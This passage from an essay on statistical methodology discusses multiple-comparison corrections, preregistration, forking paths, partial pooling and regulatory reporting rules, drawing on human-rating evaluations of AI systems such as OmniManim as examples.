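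The claim about every dimension needs no correction, because it can be wrong only if a dimension with no real advantage passes its own test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. However, requiring every test to pass reduces power. If all seven advantages are real and the tests are independent with 80% power each, all seven will pass only 21% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 97% power for each test, or less if the ratings are correlated. Rubin suggests that researchers may raise the significance threshold for each test to compensate, but this also raises the risk of a false claim. If six advantages are large and the seventh does not exist, that risk is about equal to the new threshold.

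### Lists of significant results

Most papers with several dimensions list the ones on which their system did significantly better, a claim that none of these three rules clearly covers. Rubin (2024) argues in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* that this is a set of separate claims, each with its own 5% error rate, and that researchers who correct them lose power for no good reason. Rubin cites a review by García-Pérez of 109 psychology papers that used corrections, all of which interpreted each test individually and drew no conclusion about the tests as a group.

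One of Rubin's examples is an experiment on how people would behave in a police interview. Participants who imagined having done something unlawful reported more deception (p < 0.001) and more reluctance to share information (p = 0.042). The researchers halved the significance threshold to 0.025, which made the second result non-significant, and they called their hypothesis only partly supported. Rubin argues that it was fully supported whether it required only one kind of evasion or consisted of two separate predictions. In the first case, one significant result at 0.025 was enough, and in the second, both results were significant at 0.05.

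Goeman replies persuasively that under Rubin's rules, researchers could claim without correction that teal and mauve jelly beans cause acne, but could not then claim that at least one colour does, even though the second claim follows from the first. A correction that limits the chance of any false positive avoids this contradiction, because it covers each named result and everything that follows from it. So the researchers in García-Pérez's review were not being inconsistent just by correcting their tests and then interpreting them individually.

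Rubin is right that each separate test still has a 5% error rate. The disagreement is about whether readers should care about each result separately or about the list of significant results as a whole. If a paper reports all seven dimensions with equal prominence, a reader can treat them as seven separate questions. If its abstract names only the significant ones, the list itself is a finding, and readers have reason to want protection against a false positive in it. Goeman says uncorrected tests could be defended only when all the results get equal emphasis.

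The OmniManim paper's claim about engagement and spatial presentation covers three dimensions in the comparison with GPT-5.4: engagement, freedom from overlap and layout. If the researchers had decided in advance to make the claim only if all three tests passed, they would have needed no correction, and the largest of the three p-values, 0.041, would have been low enough. If they chose those three from the seven dimensions after seeing the ratings, this justification for reporting uncorrected p-values does not hold.

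Some summaries go beyond the evidence under any of these rules. The lead over Kling O1 on complex edits in *MiVE* and the lead over Claude in *AeSlides* were not significant even without correction.

### Tests and choices that readers cannot see

One clear advantage of raw p-values is that readers with a complete list can apply whichever correction suits their question, as they can with the 14 OmniManim tests. Perneger thinks that describing the tests and the reasons for them is generally the best way to deal with multiple comparisons. But if a paper reports only three of its 14 tests, readers will correct for only those three.

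Rubin and the philosopher Deborah Mayo disagree about what happens to the error rate when researchers hide tests. Suppose a researcher runs 20 tests and reports only the thirteenth, because it is significant. For Mayo, the search is part of the test procedure, so the relevant error rate is 64% and the thirteenth hypothesis is "poorly tested". Rubin replies that the researcher has made a claim about only one hypothesis, and that the error rate for that hypothesis is still 5% because the reason for choosing a test does not change the calculation.

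This is true of the thirteenth test, but it doesn't help readers who see only the results that researchers select. If 100 teams each ran 20 independent tests of differences that did not exist, and reported only the significant results, readers would see false findings from about 64 teams. Rubin does accept that hiding results can bias a paper's broader conclusion if the hidden results were relevant and counted as evidence that no effect exists.

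Rubin also describes the view that researchers can ignore non-significant results from weak tests, because such results are not evidence for or against a difference. But even a weak test gives an estimate of the difference's size. If a system scores ten points higher than another on one dimension and about the same on six others, a reader who sees only the ten-point difference will expect too much of the system. Researchers should therefore publish the size of every difference, whether or not it is significant.

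Flexible analysis is harder to correct for, because researchers may not know how many tests to count. In 2011, the psychologists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated four common kinds of flexibility, such as choosing between outcomes and adding participants after seeing the results. Combining all four raised the false positive rate from 5% to 61%.

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that the problem can arise even when researchers run a single analysis. Researchers who look at the data before deciding which ratings to exclude or which test to run might have chosen a different analysis if the data had been different. In the running example, the percentile bootstrap interval for A against B excludes zero, but neither the signed-rank test nor the *t*-test gives a significant result. An analyst who saw that the differences were positive on most tasks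 and then chose the bootstrap would report one significant result and have no other tests to disclose.

Not everyone accepts this argument. In the comments on Gelman's (2014) blog post *In one of life's horrible ironies*, one reader doubted that a comparison could affect a result unless someone had made it. Another answered that the p-value is invalid if the choice of test depended on the data, even if the researcher calculated only one. The second reader is right, because a p-value describes what would happen in repeated studies, and in some of those the researcher would have chosen a different test. It is much harder to establish how often the choice of test depends on the data in practice.

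### What preregistration can fix

Researchers can limit these choices by preregistering the study, which means publishing the hypotheses, tests and exclusion rules before collecting data. This fixes the family of tests and lets readers check whether any planned test is missing. Researchers can also preregister one main outcome, which then needs no correction for the others.

Preregistration alone does not remove the need for correction, although textbooks often say that planned tests are exempt. If two systems do not differ, each planned test still has a 5% chance of a false positive, so running 14 tests gives 14 opportunities for one to occur. Frane finds no scientific basis for the exemption. Unplanned tests have the further problem that nobody knows how many others the researchers might have run.

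Rubin points out that a researcher might try two departures from a preregistered plan and report only the one that gave a significant result, which the plan wouldn't reveal. Rubin prefers to rely on critics who ask about obvious omissions, such as why a study of jelly beans tested only green ones. Reviewers of a rating study could likewise ask why it measured clarity but not accuracy. Such questions can expose tests that the researchers never considered, but only if someone thinks to ask them and the researchers answer honestly. Reviewers can both ask about omissions and check the study against its plan.

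Researchers can also split the tasks in half, look for differences in one half, and test only the promising ones on the other. But if the same three people rate both halves, any preference peculiar to them will appear in both, so a second panel of raters gives a better check.

### Eight tasks and fourteen tests

Correcting for multiple tests can make it impossible for a small study to find a significant result. With eight tasks, the lowest p-value a signed-rank test can give is 0.0078. With 14 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/14, or 0.0036, so even a system that wins every task cannot reach significance. Holm's procedure doesn't help, because it applies the same threshold to the smallest p-value. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can give significant results, but only if at least three of the 14 tests have the minimum p-value.

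The table shows how large a rank sum the losing system can have if the result is to be significant, assuming no ties or zero differences:

| Tasks | One test, threshold 0.05 | 14 tests, threshold 0.0036 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | not possible |
| 9 | 5 | not possible |
| 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 12 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 | 52 | 29 |

Winning eight tasks out of eight, on a dimension chosen beforehand, is good evidence about new tasks judged by the same raters. A defender of raw p-values could say that a rule is useless if it ignores such a result. But reporting the raw p-value does not make the eight tasks more informative, and a study with 14 tests has 14 opportunities to produce such a result by chance. If the systems did not differ and the tests were independent, at least one test would reach 0.0078, the p-value for eight wins out of eight, about 10% of the time.

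Running fewer tests would solve the problem without collecting more ratings. If the researchers average the seven dimensions into one overall score and compare it with the scores of two rival systems, the significance threshold for each test is 0.025, and a result can still be significant when the losing system has a rank sum of up to 2. However, the researchers could then make no claims about particular dimensions, and they would have to assume that the average is worth measuring.

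Researchers can also test dimensions in an order chosen in advance and stop at the first result that is not significant. Each test then uses the full 0.05 threshold. The chance of any false positive remains at most 5%, because one can occur only if the first dimension without a real difference produces a significant result. But a single nonsignificant result early in the order ends the testing, however strong the later results would be.

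Researchers who need all 14 results need about 80% more tasks to keep 80% power after a Bonferroni correction than they would for an uncorrected test, or roughly 36 instead of 20, by a normal approximation. The added cost is modest compared with what studies already spend on raters. However, neither extra tasks nor correction addresses differences between raters, which were the main problem in the emoji study.

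### Partial pooling

Some statisticians would replace correction with a model that estimates all the differences together. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, treat the true values as draws from a common distribution. Their model uses partial pooling, which pulls each estimate towards the overall average, more strongly when the estimate is uncertain or the true values seem to vary little. A Bonferroni correction instead leaves the estimates unchanged and widens their intervals.

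If *z* is the difference between two estimates divided by its standard error, partial pooling reduces it to

$$z_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{z}{\sqrt{1 + s^2/\tau^2}}$$

where *s* is the standard error of each estimate and τ is the standard deviation of the true values. Suppose *z* is 2.5, which is above the usual threshold of 1.96. If *s* and τ are equal, pooling reduces it to 1.8, and the difference is no longer significant. If the true values vary three times as much as the errors, it falls only to 2.4. The model therefore corrects heavily when the data suggest that the systems are similar and lightly when they clearly differ.

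Gelman and colleagues illustrate this with a study of test coaching in eight schools. The raw estimates of the benefit ranged from −3 to 28 points, but most had standard errors of 10 or more. Pooling narrowed the range to between 5 and 11 points. The researchers then simulated 1,000 similar studies, each with 28 comparisons between schools:

| | Separate estimates | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
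| Studies with at least one significant difference | 47% | 5% |
| Comparisons that were significant | 7% | 0.5% |
| Significant comparisons in the right direction | 63% | 89% |

Without pooling, more than a third of the significant differences had the wrong sign, although no two schools were exactly equal. This supports the view that multiple testing is a problem even when every null hypothesis is false.

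Gelman and colleagues also say that pooling doesn't reduce power as many traditional corrections do, but these simulations can't show that, because they include no Bonferroni or Holm correction. In them, pooling found far fewer real differences than uncorrected tests did. In another example, which compared average mathematics scores across US states, pooling produced more confident claims than a false discovery rate correction did. The true differences were large, so the model pooled very little.

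Partial pooling suits a comparison of many AI systems on one dimension because the estimates all measure the same thing. In the emoji study, the estimated real variance between systems was zero when raters were treated as random, so a simple pooling model would give all eight systems the same score. A fuller Bayesian model would keep some differences but show how uncertain they were.

Pooling across dimensions is harder to justify. OmniManim's lead over GPT-5.4 averaged 5 points but ranged from −2.4 on visual consistency to 16.4 on freedom from overlap. A basic model would raise the estimate for visual consistency towards 5, even though a tool designed to arrange objects on screen may have no advantage there. Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that analysing several outcomes usually requires a more elaborate model, which shares information only between related measures.

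In a 2022 review of an earlier paper by Rubin, Greenland agreed with Rubin's position on correction but criticised the lack of any option between correcting and doing nothing. Multilevel models are one such option, but they need enough systems or dimensions to estimate how much the true values vary, and a study with two rival systems and three raters is too small.

### Rules for medical trials

In medical research, the *New England Journal of Medicine* has told authors since 2019 not to report p-values for secondary and exploratory outcomes unless the trial's plan specified a method of correction. *The NEJM Issues New Guidelines on Statistical Reporting* (2019), a critical commentary, quotes the rule. The journal tells authors to give estimates with 95% confidence intervals instead, and to state that they have not adjusted the intervals and that the conclusions "may not be reproducible".

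The commentary supports restricting p-values to cases where their error rates are meaningful, but objects to treating intervals differently. The objection is sound, because a 95% interval that excludes zero normally corresponds to a p-value below 0.05, so a reader who looks for such intervals is running the same uncorrected tests. The rule still has some value, because an interval shows how large or small a difference could be and the rule requires an explicit warning.

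The US Food and Drug Administration takes a similar approach in *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), its guidance for companies that test drugs. It divides outcomes into primary, secondary and exploratory. It is strictest about trials with several primary outcomes where "success on any one alone could be considered sufficient" (quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals), because these have a higher error rate. Frane calculates that an ineffective drug tested on five independent outcomes has a 23% chance of appearing to work on at least one. If the drug must succeed on all five, no correction is necessary.

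A drug company can't choose its main outcome after seeing the results and expect the regulator to approve the drug. AI researchers rarely face a comparable check, but they could still adopt the useful part of these rules by naming one main comparison in advance, correcting the p-values for any others they draw conclusions from, and giving estimates and intervals for the rest.

### What "exploratory" can justify

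Researchers often defend uncorrected tests by calling their study exploratory. The FDA accepts this defense for drug trials because exploratory outcomes generally do not support definitive conclusions. But Perneger, who opposes most correction, considers correction acceptable in a search without prior hypotheses. Greenland and Hofman go further, warning that uncorrected results are likely to be very misleading when a highly exploratory study is meant to guide decisions about which of many weak leads to pursue.

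The two positions are compatible if the label limits what researchers conclude. Someone who only describes 14 differences makes no claim that could be a false positive. But if a team spends a year improving a system because of one uncorrected result, the number of other results matters. Greenland and Hofman accept informal judgement in place of correction when a study has one focused question and a few closely related tests, and reports all the tests with equal emphasis and detail.

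Yao and colleagues' study of AI agents for medical research shows how the "exploratory" label can work and where it can fail. In keeping with an exploratory study, they disclosed that they had not corrected their p-values, including those for six comparisons by model, and gave intervals for all five outcomes in one table. Also in keeping with the label, they described the advantage of the extra research package in the abstract as directional and smaller than the noise in the experts' ratings. The two experts' scores for the same output differed by 0.67 points on average, while the gap between the two groups was 0.39.

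Yao and colleagues are less restrained in the discussion section, where they offer explanations for the differences. GPT-5.4's average was 1.25 points higher with the package, and they suggest that the package may have made up for weaknesses in the model's unaided work. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average was lower, and they suggest that the extra detail may have added complexity without increasing the experts' confidence. For each model, these explanations rest on one or two outputs without the package and two with it. Differences based on so few outputs could easily be noise and don't need explaining, and the paper itself repeatedly calls them descriptive.

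To justify raw p-values by calling its analysis exploratory, a paper has to disclose more than a confirmatory study would, because readers have no prior plan to check it against. They need to know every dimension, rival system and subgroup the researchers compared, including those left out of the tables. They also need to know the exclusion rules, when data collection stopped, and which of these decisions were made after someone had seen the ratings. With exact p-values or intervals for all the comparisons, readers can then apply their own correction.

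The wording must also stay exploratory throughout the paper. Writing in the abstract that a system "outperforms" its rival on layout is a confirmatory claim, even if the researchers call the analysis exploratory in the methods section. They can instead describe the lead as a hypothesis and test it on new tasks with new raters. A single planned test of layout would then need no correction.
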